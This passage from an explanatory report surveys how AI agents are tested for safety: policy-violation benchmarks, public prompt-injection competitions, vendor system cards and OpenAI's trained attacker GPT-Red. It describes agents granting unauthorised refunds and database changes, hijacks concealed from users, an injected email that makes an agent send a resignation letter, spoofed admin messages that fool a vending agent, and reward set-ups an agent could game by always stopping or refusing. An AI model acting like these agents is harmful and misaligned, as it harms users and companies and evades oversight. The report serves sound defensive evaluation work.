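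These rates may not apply to current agents, since the models date from 2024. CRAFT also had the full policy, which a real customer might not have. But it only adjusted its replies within a conversation, while a persistent customer could also learn from one attempt to the next.

### Giving credit only when no rule was broken

A company wants agents that finish tasks and follow the rules while doing so. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), also from IBM, combines the two requirements in one measure for agents that work through a web browser:

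Completion under policy = tasks completed with no rule broken ÷ all tasks

Suppose agent A completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 15 of those 80, while agent B completes 70 and breaks a rule in 3 of them. A completes ten more tasks than B, but B completes more tasks without breaking a rule, 67 to 65.

That two-point lead may understate B's advantage. The measure gives zero to both an unfinished task and a finished task that broke a rule, although the rule violation may cost the company more. An agent that completed 60 tasks and broke no rules would score 60, below A's 65. But a company willing to give up one clean completion to avoid one violation should prefer that agent, because it has five fewer clean completions than A and 15 fewer violations. A later section covers other ways of combining the scores.

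Completion under policy also does not count violations in unfinished tasks. An agent that deletes a customer's record and then gets stuck scores the same as one that stops safely. Levy and colleagues therefore report a separate risk ratio, which divides the number of violations by the number of rules that applied.

*ST-WebAgentBench* has 375 tasks in three business applications and attaches one or more rules to each, such as asking the user before deleting a record. Levy and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4o. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. The rate of completion without violations fell from 18.2% with one rule in force to 7.1% with five or more, although the completion rate counting rule-breaking runs hardly changed. Real companies often have dozens of rules, so a test with only one or two could overstate how well an agent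 would perform there.

A small gap between the two scores can also be misleading. The agent WebVoyager completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without breaking policy. Levy and colleagues attribute the gap's size to the fact that the agent rarely got far enough for the rules to apply. Command R+ looked secure on AgentDojo for a similar reason.

Cao and colleagues applied the same idea to τ-bench. They used a judge based on GPT-5 to check each successful run for six kinds of violation, including forbidden actions, false statements about the policy and invented data. The table gives the retail results in percent.

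| Model | Success | Success, no violation | Pass^4 | Pass^4, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 58 | 24 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61 | 27 | 31 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68 | 16 | 46 | 3 |

Mistral Large 3 beat Kimi K2 Thinking on τ-bench's own score but fell behind when rule violations were also counted. Across the shop and airline tasks, the share of a model's successes that contained at least one violation ranged from 27% to 78%.

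In the airline runs, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of each model's violations. The rest were mainly false statements, misread wishes, and promises that the agent did not carry out. An invented price can mislead a customer badly, but preventing invented prices won't stop unauthorised refunds. A company that uses completion under policy therefore has to decide which rules count and report violations by type. Cao and colleagues also reviewed the airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but this review could not reveal violations the judge had missed.

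### Forbidden actions that a judge overlooks

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined missed violations. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks with ordinary simulated customers. Without extra safeguards, the agents changed the database against a policy that called for no change in 11.1% of all runs. The rate was 19.3% on airline tasks and 0.8% on retail tasks. These percentages cover all tasks, while Nakash and colleagues' 42.5% covers only tasks with a forbidden request, so the two studies' results are closer than they appear.

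Two people then labelled 120 runs and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini, which read the conversation and the tool calls, passed all 11. Giving it the policy did not help. The strongest judge still passed 6. When it also had the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct runs. In one example, the agent cancelled a reservation in violation of the policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed the run.

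A simple program with no language model, which checks only whether the task called for a change and whether one happened, caught all 11. It could not have missed any, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if an unexpected change had occurred. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the human labellers found any wrong decision about changing data. The program caught 24 of these, τ²-Bench's own scoring caught 40, and the GPT-4.1 mini judge caught between 6 and 9, depending on its inputs.

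A company cannot apply τ²-Bench's scoring directly to live conversations, because nobody has written down the correct outcome in advance. But it can specify which types of request should ever lead to a change, which is enough for the simple check. Foundry's task adherence evaluator also relies on a judge, so a team could use the same check to look for violations the evaluator misses.

### Searching for accidents nobody has tested

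τ-bench can reveal only the accidents that its tasks happen to provoke. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), published in March, presents SafeAudit, a program that searches for others. Its simulated users are harmless or unclear about what they want, and the danger lies in how the agent uses its tools.

SafeAudit first has a language model list sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger and work out where each could go wrong. The agent might choose one of several matching contacts without asking, use an outdated account number, or fail to check whether an action took effect. A model then turns each pattern into specific test cases with different users, such as a finance chief running payroll or someone who told the agent to decide for itself.

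In one case, the user wants the agent to reply to an invoice email and use the payment link in it. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from another email, which may be malicious. The money could then go to the wrong place even though every step looks reasonable.

Chen and colleagues also used these cases to look for gaps in three existing safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm. For each benchmark test, a model wrote a specific rule to prevent the failure. They reduced these rules to a small set that still covered the benchmark's cases, then added them to the agent's instructions one at a time. If a new case still led to an unsafe action after they had added the last rule, they counted it as not covered by the benchmark.

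With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 12.8% to 78.0% of the new cases were uncovered, depending on which of 12 environments it worked in. SafeAudit found a higher share than an adapted version of SIRAJ, the Microsoft test generator described earlier, in 31 of 36 comparisons. GPT-5 did much better, with 6.6% to 13.4% uncovered in the five environments where the team tested it. The judge that labelled actions as unsafe was about 91.5% accurate, so some of GPT-5's figures are no larger than the judge's error rate.

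The uncovered share reflects both gaps in the benchmarks and agents' failures to follow rules. If an agent ignores a relevant rule, the case counts as uncovered even though the benchmark tested for the problem. In the same five environments, the share for Qwen3-32B was 27.8% to 46.4%, and much of the difference from GPT-5 is probably due to how well each model follows rules. The study is therefore better evidence that an agent can pass a benchmark and still cause accidents than it is of how many accidents the benchmark missed.

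### Who has to fix a broken rule?

If the travel agent refunds $480 to a polite customer who only asked, the company could call it a quality defect or a safety failure. Researchers also classify policy violations differently. Levy and colleagues count any breach of an organisation's policy as a safety failure, a breach of the user's preferences as a loss of trust, and a breach of task instructions as a loss of task success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists policy violations among reliability failures, alongside wrong information and incomplete transactions. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned set of τ-bench airline tasks has separate columns for accuracy and safety.

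Whether a violation is labelled a quality failure or a safety failure matters because a quality team that works with averages may accept an agent that gets 95% of tasks right, even if the other 5% include unauthorised payments. The harm to the company is the same whether or not the customer meant to cheat, so the severity of a violation should depend on what the rule protects. An unauthorised refund therefore belongs in the safety results even when a quality test finds it, while a missing greeting does not, even if the policy requires one.

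The cause of the violation is a better guide to who should fix it. If software can enforce the rule, the tool developers should fix it. For example, τ-bench's tools reject a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for. The refund limit suggested earlier for the payment software works the same way whether the request comes from an honest customer, a dishonest one or a hotel review. The booking tools can also check whether a customer bought insurance, so the agent doesn't have to rely on the customer's word.

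A security team that only tries to detect dishonest customers would leave much of the problem unsolved. In the IBM test, 42.5% of plain requests succeeded, and even a perfect detector of deception would not have stopped them.

Sometimes the policy itself is unclear. Im's two labellers read the same policy and initially agreed on whether a run complied with it in 65% of cases. After discussing the criteria, they agreed in 74%, still not far above chance. If two careful readers interpret a rule differently, its author has to clarify it before anyone can hold the agent to it.

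Both kinds of test need to run again after a repair, whoever makes it. Im added a language model that checked each proposed database change, and then further safeguards that could send the change back for correction or end the conversation. None of these combinations significantly reduced the forbidden changes. In the runs Im traced, the checking model also rejected valid requests because the summary it received left out the order's status and the fact that the customer had already proved their identity.

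## Public attack competitions and what they show about capable models

A company that moves its agent to a better model can expect it to complete more tasks, and may assume it will also be harder to attack. Public competitions can test this assumption by giving hundreds of people the same scenarios, a choice of models and cash rewards for successful attacks. Gray Swan, the security company that helped create AgentHarm, has run two large competitions against agents.

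### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long contest in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and tried about 1.8 million times to attack agents built on 22 models. The 44 scenarios used simulated tools. In one, the attacker tried to get a medical assistant to open another patient's records. In another, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and the attacker tried to make it buy a gun.

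Over 62,000 attacks succeeded, and participants got every model to show every type of forbidden behaviour. The table gives average success rates in percent. Direct attacks came through the chat, and indirect attacks came through content the agent read.

| Attacker's goal | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0 | – |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
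| Take a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Indirect attacks were almost nine times as successful as direct ones at causing prohibited actions. A developer who attacked these agents only through the chat window would have badly underestimated the danger.

The average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions rather than by attempts, and a session can probably include several attempts. The averaging may also give small groups of attacks extra weight.

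The model rankings are now out of date, but how attacks transfer between models still matters. Attacks that broke the more robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of the tested behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. So if the travel company uses a second model to check its agent's refunds, an attack that fools the agent may also fool the checker, especially if both models come from the same developer.

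### Hijacks that the user cannot see

Gray Swan's next agent competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena, covered only attacks delivered through outside content. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes the first round, held in late 2025. That round had 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

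Each scenario starts partway through a conversation in which the user has asked for something harmless. The attacker writes one piece of the content the agent will read next. In one scenario, the user wants a summary of urgent emails and the attacker controls a marketing email. The attacker tries to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

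An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language-model judge then read the agent's visible reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the hijack. The attack passed only if every score was above 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the judge.

The concealment rule targets hijacks that the user is unlikely to notice, which AgentDojo's scores cannot distinguish from other hijacks. Nasr and colleagues used a similar rule in their human competition on AgentDojo, counting an attack only if the agent also completed the user's task. Their automated attackers only had to reach the attacker's goal, yet the humans still outperformed them.

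Participants in the IPI Arena made 271,588 attack attempts, not counting duplicates, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The Claude and GPT families had notably lower rates than the others.

The concealment rule makes all these rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions also passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% figures are more relevant to a company that would lose money whether or not the user noticed. On that measure, Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus, compared with 17 times under the concealment rule.

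Even a success rate of 0.5% per attempt produces many successful attacks over thousands of attempts. After about 12,000 attempts, participants had broken Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successes grew roughly linearly for every model, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would rarely have this information. However, most participants were not expert attackers. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single person contributed every version of it, and several models would have looked safer without that person's attacks.

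### Are more capable models harder to hijack?

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to hijack. GPQA scores account for only about 10% of the variation in attack success (the square of the correlation).

The correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.3), but this doesn't rule out a relationship. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with capability either strongly protecting models or making them slightly easier to attack.

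Models with similar capabilities can differ in robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. In the 2025 competition, o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to break.

Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and almost no difference to o3-mini. In a later test, Kimi K2 followed 30% of the injections with reasoning and 35% without it.

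Within the Claude family, however, robustness rose with capability. The attack success rate was 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. This could be an effect of capability, or Anthropic may have trained its larger models differently. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

Later results support them. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small, inexpensive model, but it resisted the adaptive attackers described in the AgentDojo section far better than Qwen3.6-35B did. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports a large improvement for Haiku 5.5. A developer can evidently make a small model resistant to such attacks.

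A more capable agent may be better at recognising an injection, but it is also better at carrying one out, as Command R+'s results on AgentDojo suggested. The IPI Arena reduced the second effect by using harmful actions close to the agent's existing task, which most of the models could probably perform. If the attackers' goals had been harder, the same 13 models might have shown a positive correlation between capability and attack success.

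### Turning human attacks into automated tests

A competition takes weeks, so developers need a way to use its results to test later models. They can replay a fixed set of successful attacks or have an automated attacker develop new ones for the same scenarios.

Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 competition for a replay test, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. With one attack per behaviour, the 19 models they tested broke the rules for 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attacks, the figure was close to 100% for most models. Little more than a year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported that the company had retired ART because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. OpenAI likewise reports in *GPT-Red* that its latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests.

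The results for Claude Opus 4.5 depend heavily on the choice of attacks. The benchmark figures in the last three rows come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All human attempts in the IPI Arena, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Replay of 2,679 IPI Arena attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% |
| Strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
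| The same benchmark, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| The same benchmark, 100 attempts | 63.0% |

Replay results also depend on which model the attacks originally broke. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in their set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A replay set made up of attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look almost invulnerable. Results also vary by chance, and many attacks that had broken a model failed when the researchers repeated them on that same model.

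The public release is of limited use to outsiders. Gray Swan published the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they had not worked on any closed model, so blocking them is no evidence that a closed model is secure. The environment is more useful because testers can write their own attacks for it. Gray Swan also offers to run the full set of attacks on request, and it gives developers the attacks on their own models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but once they have trained a model on those attacks, its success in blocking them is weaker evidence that it will block new ones.

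Anthropic replaced ART with a newer IPI benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they transferred well between models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, in which case the comparison understates Claude's lead.

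Anthropic also proposed the original competition and advised on its design. Its involvement is a reason for caution, since its models came out best. However, Gray Swan ran the contest, and participants saw the models only under random names.

Replay takes few resources and is repeatable, so it suits comparing versions of an agent and checking that an update has not reintroduced an old weakness. A developer needs an adaptive attacker with a stated budget to measure resistance to new attacks. Anthropic reports adaptive attacks separately for coding, computer use and browsing, and OpenAI's trained attacker GPT-Red, covered in the next section, has also worked on competition scenarios.

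The same model can do much worse against adaptive attacks than against replayed ones. VentureBeat reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, compared with 5.5% after 15 attempts in the replay test. The two tests used different scenarios, so the type of attack may not explain the whole gap. With safeguards, the success rate against the browser agent fell to 0.5%.

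The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, the same attacker could probably succeed in less than about 2.3% of all such situations.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further IPI Arena rounds through August 2026 and a three-week public bug bounty against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. This brings the competitions closer to deployed agents than the first round, for which Gray Swan asked developers to turn off their filters. The results of that round therefore applied to the models rather than the systems customers use.

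### How Anthropic and Google present their results

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports some misuse results next to a measure of over-refusal. In one test, the model, acting as a coding agent, received 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times without the additional safeguards it may use in production. The table gives the results in percent.

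| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.4 | 99.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4 | 91.6 |

Sonnet 5 refused the most malicious requests, 3.4 percentage points more than Opus 5, but it completed 8.3 points fewer of the permitted ones. The refusal rates alone would not show that second difference. In the same card, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of 112 malicious computer-use tasks, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8. That test has no matching permitted tasks, so the increase could partly reflect a greater tendency to over-refuse.

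According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the model improved on Opus 5 in coding, computer use and professional work, and it rarely refused harmless requests. It did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. But when tested as an agent without production safeguards, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models Anthropic compared, and the highest rate of helping with permitted security tasks. According to the card, it is also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

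A single combined safety score could have hidden the weaker refusal of malicious users. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), includes the improved resistance to prompt injection in its summary of safety gains. A company whose customers might try to misuse its agent would also need the refusal results.

Safeguards outside the model also block legitimate requests. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms from its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and replies. These classifiers will therefore block some legitimate security work that the model itself would have helped with. A test without safeguards cannot measure this, so customers also need over-refusal results for the complete system.

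Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is organised around severe harms, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Its chapter on misuse safeguards separates coverage evaluations from adversarial robustness. Coverage probably means whether the safeguards respond to every kind of request they should block, while robustness is how well they withstand jailbreaks.

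This distinction is useful because a filter can be hard to trick on the topics it covers and still miss another topic entirely. But Google's robustness results concern people seeking help with cyber, chemical or biological harm. They correspond to Anthropic's results for its cyber and biological safeguards, and ranking them against Anthropic's browser-hijacking rates would be a mistake.

Google also attacks its models continuously, using automated red teaming in which an internal team targets Gemini in realistic situations. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, May 2025) announced a white paper on how the company had made Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date". Google describes this red teaming as the core technique and credits it with significantly increasing Gemini's protection against indirect injection during tool use.

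Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in the IPI Arena. Both findings can be true, since Google compared the model with its own predecessors, while the competition compared it with other developers' models and turned off outside filters. Outside testing did show improvement in Google's next generation. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. VentureBeat points out that Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave only relative improvements, without the absolute rates a customer would need to compare it with a competitor.

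### Which safety scores should rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) warns that developers can present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. The study compared scores on common safety benchmarks with general capability and training compute across dozens of models, and found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Scores on such benchmarks will rise with each new generation of models even if developers do no additional safety work.

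By this standard, the competitions measured something that capability scores do not already show. But *Safetywashing* also cautions that a low correlation with those scores does not make a benchmark good. A test scored by coin flips would also have a correlation near zero. The competition results have better support than random scores would, because the models ranked in a broadly similar order when the researchers replayed the attacks.

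A high correlation isn't always a flaw either. An agent that emails the wrong person has made an ordinary mistake, and a more capable agent should make fewer such mistakes. The expectations in the table are inferences from the tests covered so far.

| Measure | Expected change as capability rises | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents during ordinary tasks | Fewer | The agent understands instructions and tools better |
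| Refusal of openly harmful requests | Little change | The agent understands the request already, so refusal depends on training |
| Harm done once the agent agrees to misuse | More | The agent carries out the harmful task better |
| Success of indirect injections | Could go either way | The agent may recognise attacks better, but can also carry them out better |
| Over-refusal | Possibly less | The agent can better distinguish harmless requests from similar harmful ones |

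Users benefit from fewer accidents whatever the cause, but fewer accidents aren't evidence that the agent will also refuse to help criminals or ignore planted instructions. If the travel company's new agent sends fewer confirmations to the wrong passenger, the company should still repeat its tests with hotel reviews that contain planted instructions.

To show that a safety method works, a developer needs to compare models of roughly equal capability, such as the same model with and without the method. *Safetywashing* calls the goal differential safety progress, meaning safety gains beyond those that come with gains in other abilities. Comparing a new model with last year's cannot isolate this progress, because the developer has usually changed both the model's capability and its safety training.

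## GPT-Red: a trained attacker used on production agents

Replayed attacks become less informative as models improve, so OpenAI trains attackers that improve too. It uses them to look for weaknesses in its agents, then trains the agents on the attacks they find. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT models have become much harder to hijack as a result. But the attacker used to test a model also helped train it, so a good result is weaker evidence that the model would resist other attackers.

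### The Atlas attacker and the resignation letter

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its built-in agent can read pages, click and type for the user, including on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to find prompt injections that work on this agent.

OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which suits goals such as a bank transfer, where the agent may take many steps before it is clear whether the injection worked. Before submitting an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator and revise it several times. The simulator returns a full record of how the Atlas agent would react to the draft. This record includes the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over real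 ones.

The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

In one demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email while working, treated its instructions as genuine, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

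A coherence evaluator could score a clear, polite resignation letter 5 out of 5, so a tester has to check which emails the agent sent. In AgentDojo, this run would count towards the targeted attack success rate but not utility under attack.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. One such round produced a new browser-agent model, which OpenAI had rolled out to all Atlas users by December 2025. The company also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and it can imitate techniques seen in real attacks. It published no success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

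OpenAI does not expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely. It advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to take "whatever action is needed".

### Keeping a trained attacker from repeating itself

Perez and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker repeat whatever worked. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) by separating the choice of goals from the writing of attacks.

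First, a language model lists many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test. For example, a goal might be to make the target urge the user to exercise, and its test checks whether the reply does so. The attacker then learns to write attacks that pass these tests. This works well for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's goal could be almost anything the user did not ask for. A single classifier, such as one for offensive language, could not score such varied goals.

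Even with varied goals, the attacker settled on a few tactics. Beutel and colleagues therefore let it make several attempts in a row and rewarded it for attacks that both succeeded and differed in style from its earlier ones.

Much of the variety in GPT-Red's attacks comes from its opponents. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then added defenders with different strengths, which encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. Attacks found against one of nine defenders did not always work on the other eight.

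### One round of GPT-Red's training

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. The company started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. GPT-Red trains by self-play, meaning that the attacker and a group of defenders improve by competing with each other. The paper *GPT-Red* describes each round in detail:

1. The training software selects a defender and a task, such as answering a question from a set of files.
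2. It selects a place for the attack, such as the body of an email, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response. It then submits one final attack, and the trial runs do not count.
4. Program code and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
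5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. Further checks establish whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the task. Both models then learn from their rewards.

GPT-Red can change only one tool result or a few unimportant files. It cannot edit privileged files, such as those that hold the user's standing instructions. Without these limits, it could learn to win by tampering with the search tool, which the author of a web page could not do.

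Another rule ensures that the user's task can still be completed. If GPT-Red replaces an image that the defender needs, the new image must still contain the facts required for the answer. Otherwise, the defender would fail the task even if it resisted the attack.

In self-play, defenders faced an improving attacker and became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. Later versions of the attacker were generally better at breaking both old and new defenders. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker became good mainly at breaking the defender it had practised on.

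### Why the defender must also finish its task

The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Suppose a customer asks the travel company's agent to recommend a hotel, and one hotel review contains an instruction to pay a refund. The table uses simplified rewards of 0 and 1 because OpenAI does not publish its exact values.

| What the agent does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward, both conditions | Defender's reward, resistance only |
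|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a hotel, pays no refund | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops without doing either | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends a hotel and pays the refund | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays the refund, recommends no hotel | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depended only on resisting the attack, an agent could earn the maximum reward by always stopping. An agent that does its job safely in 70% of runs, stops in 10% and pays the refund in 20% would average 0.8, and always stopping would raise that to 1. When the reward also requires doing the job, the same agent averages 0.7, and always stopping would reduce that to 0.

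Always stopping would also leave GPT-Red with nothing to learn from, because every attack, promising or poor, would earn 0. Neither model would then improve further.

But the simplified reward gives an agent no more for stopping than for being hijacked. An agent that suspects an attack gains nothing by stopping, even though an unfinished task usually harms the user less than an unauthorised refund. A developer could give partial credit for stopping, but too much would bring back the original problem.

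GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, where the user asks for something harmful. In these environments, the defender's reward rises as its answer becomes less harmful, and the paper describes no reward for being useful. A defender that refuses everything could therefore score well, so jailbreak training needs a check for over-refusal even more than injection training does.

### What GPT-Red achieved as an attacker

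OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the human competition described in the previous section. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training. According to the company's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

The 13% figure for humans is more likely to be the success rate of individual attacks than the share of scenarios that people could break with unlimited attempts. In the competition, participants broke even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios. OpenAI's researchers started from environments that each contained a human-written attack and replaced that attack with a new one.

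GPT-Red could also rehearse on GPT-5.1 before submitting its attack. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote an attack without rehearsing, and much better when it could rehearse. Part of GPT-Red's lead over the humans therefore comes from access to the target. Training also helped, since GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries. The researchers caution that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

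A second test used a real agent. Vendy, built by the company Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy and a close simulation to practise on, then let it attack the live agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals:

- cutting the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50
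- ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50
- cancelling another customer's order

The attack used false message data to make GPT-Red look like a trusted administrator. A test with honest customers would probably not reveal this weakness. Ordinary software could check the sender's identity before the agent changes a price or cancels an order, just as it could enforce the travel company's refund limit. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing in July 2026.

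Three successes in three attempts on one machine show that an attack rehearsed in simulation can work on a live agent, but they do not establish a success rate for other agents, especially those that an attacker could not copy so closely.

A third test covered ten data-theft scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training. The target was a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without attack training each worked through the scenarios three times, carrying lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded on harder ones. This is evidence that attack training helps on harder scenarios, but with only ten scenarios, it is weaker evidence of how much.

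### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI then reported that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. In a direct injection, the user writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions, for instance to make the model reveal a secret PIN.

Indirect injections succeeded more often than direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives indirect success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the smaller Terra and 2.94% for the smaller Luna. Sol's rate is about 75 times the widely quoted 0.05% for direct attacks, and it is the more relevant figure for a company whose agent reads email.

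The headline figures from the various tests count different things:

| Test | Target | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, competition scenarios | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios | 84% |
| Human attackers, same setting | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios | 13% |
| Vending machine | Live agent | Goals | 3 of 3 |
| Data theft | Agent on GPT-5.4 mini | Scenarios, at each level of attacker effort | More than GPT-5.5 |
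| GPT-Red, direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts | 3.77% |

The table's 84% counts scenarios, while its 3.77% averages over attempts, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If each attempt had a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would break a scenario about 54% of the time, or somewhat less often if scenarios differ in difficulty. When OpenAI counted attempts for every model, the success rate fell steadily from one model to the next, so the improvement is real, but its size can't be calculated from the table.

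OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on saved attacks and got very different results. The figures for connected apps and for search and function calls come from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and apply to Sol.

| Saved attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the competition | 0% |
| Known attacks through connected apps | 0% |
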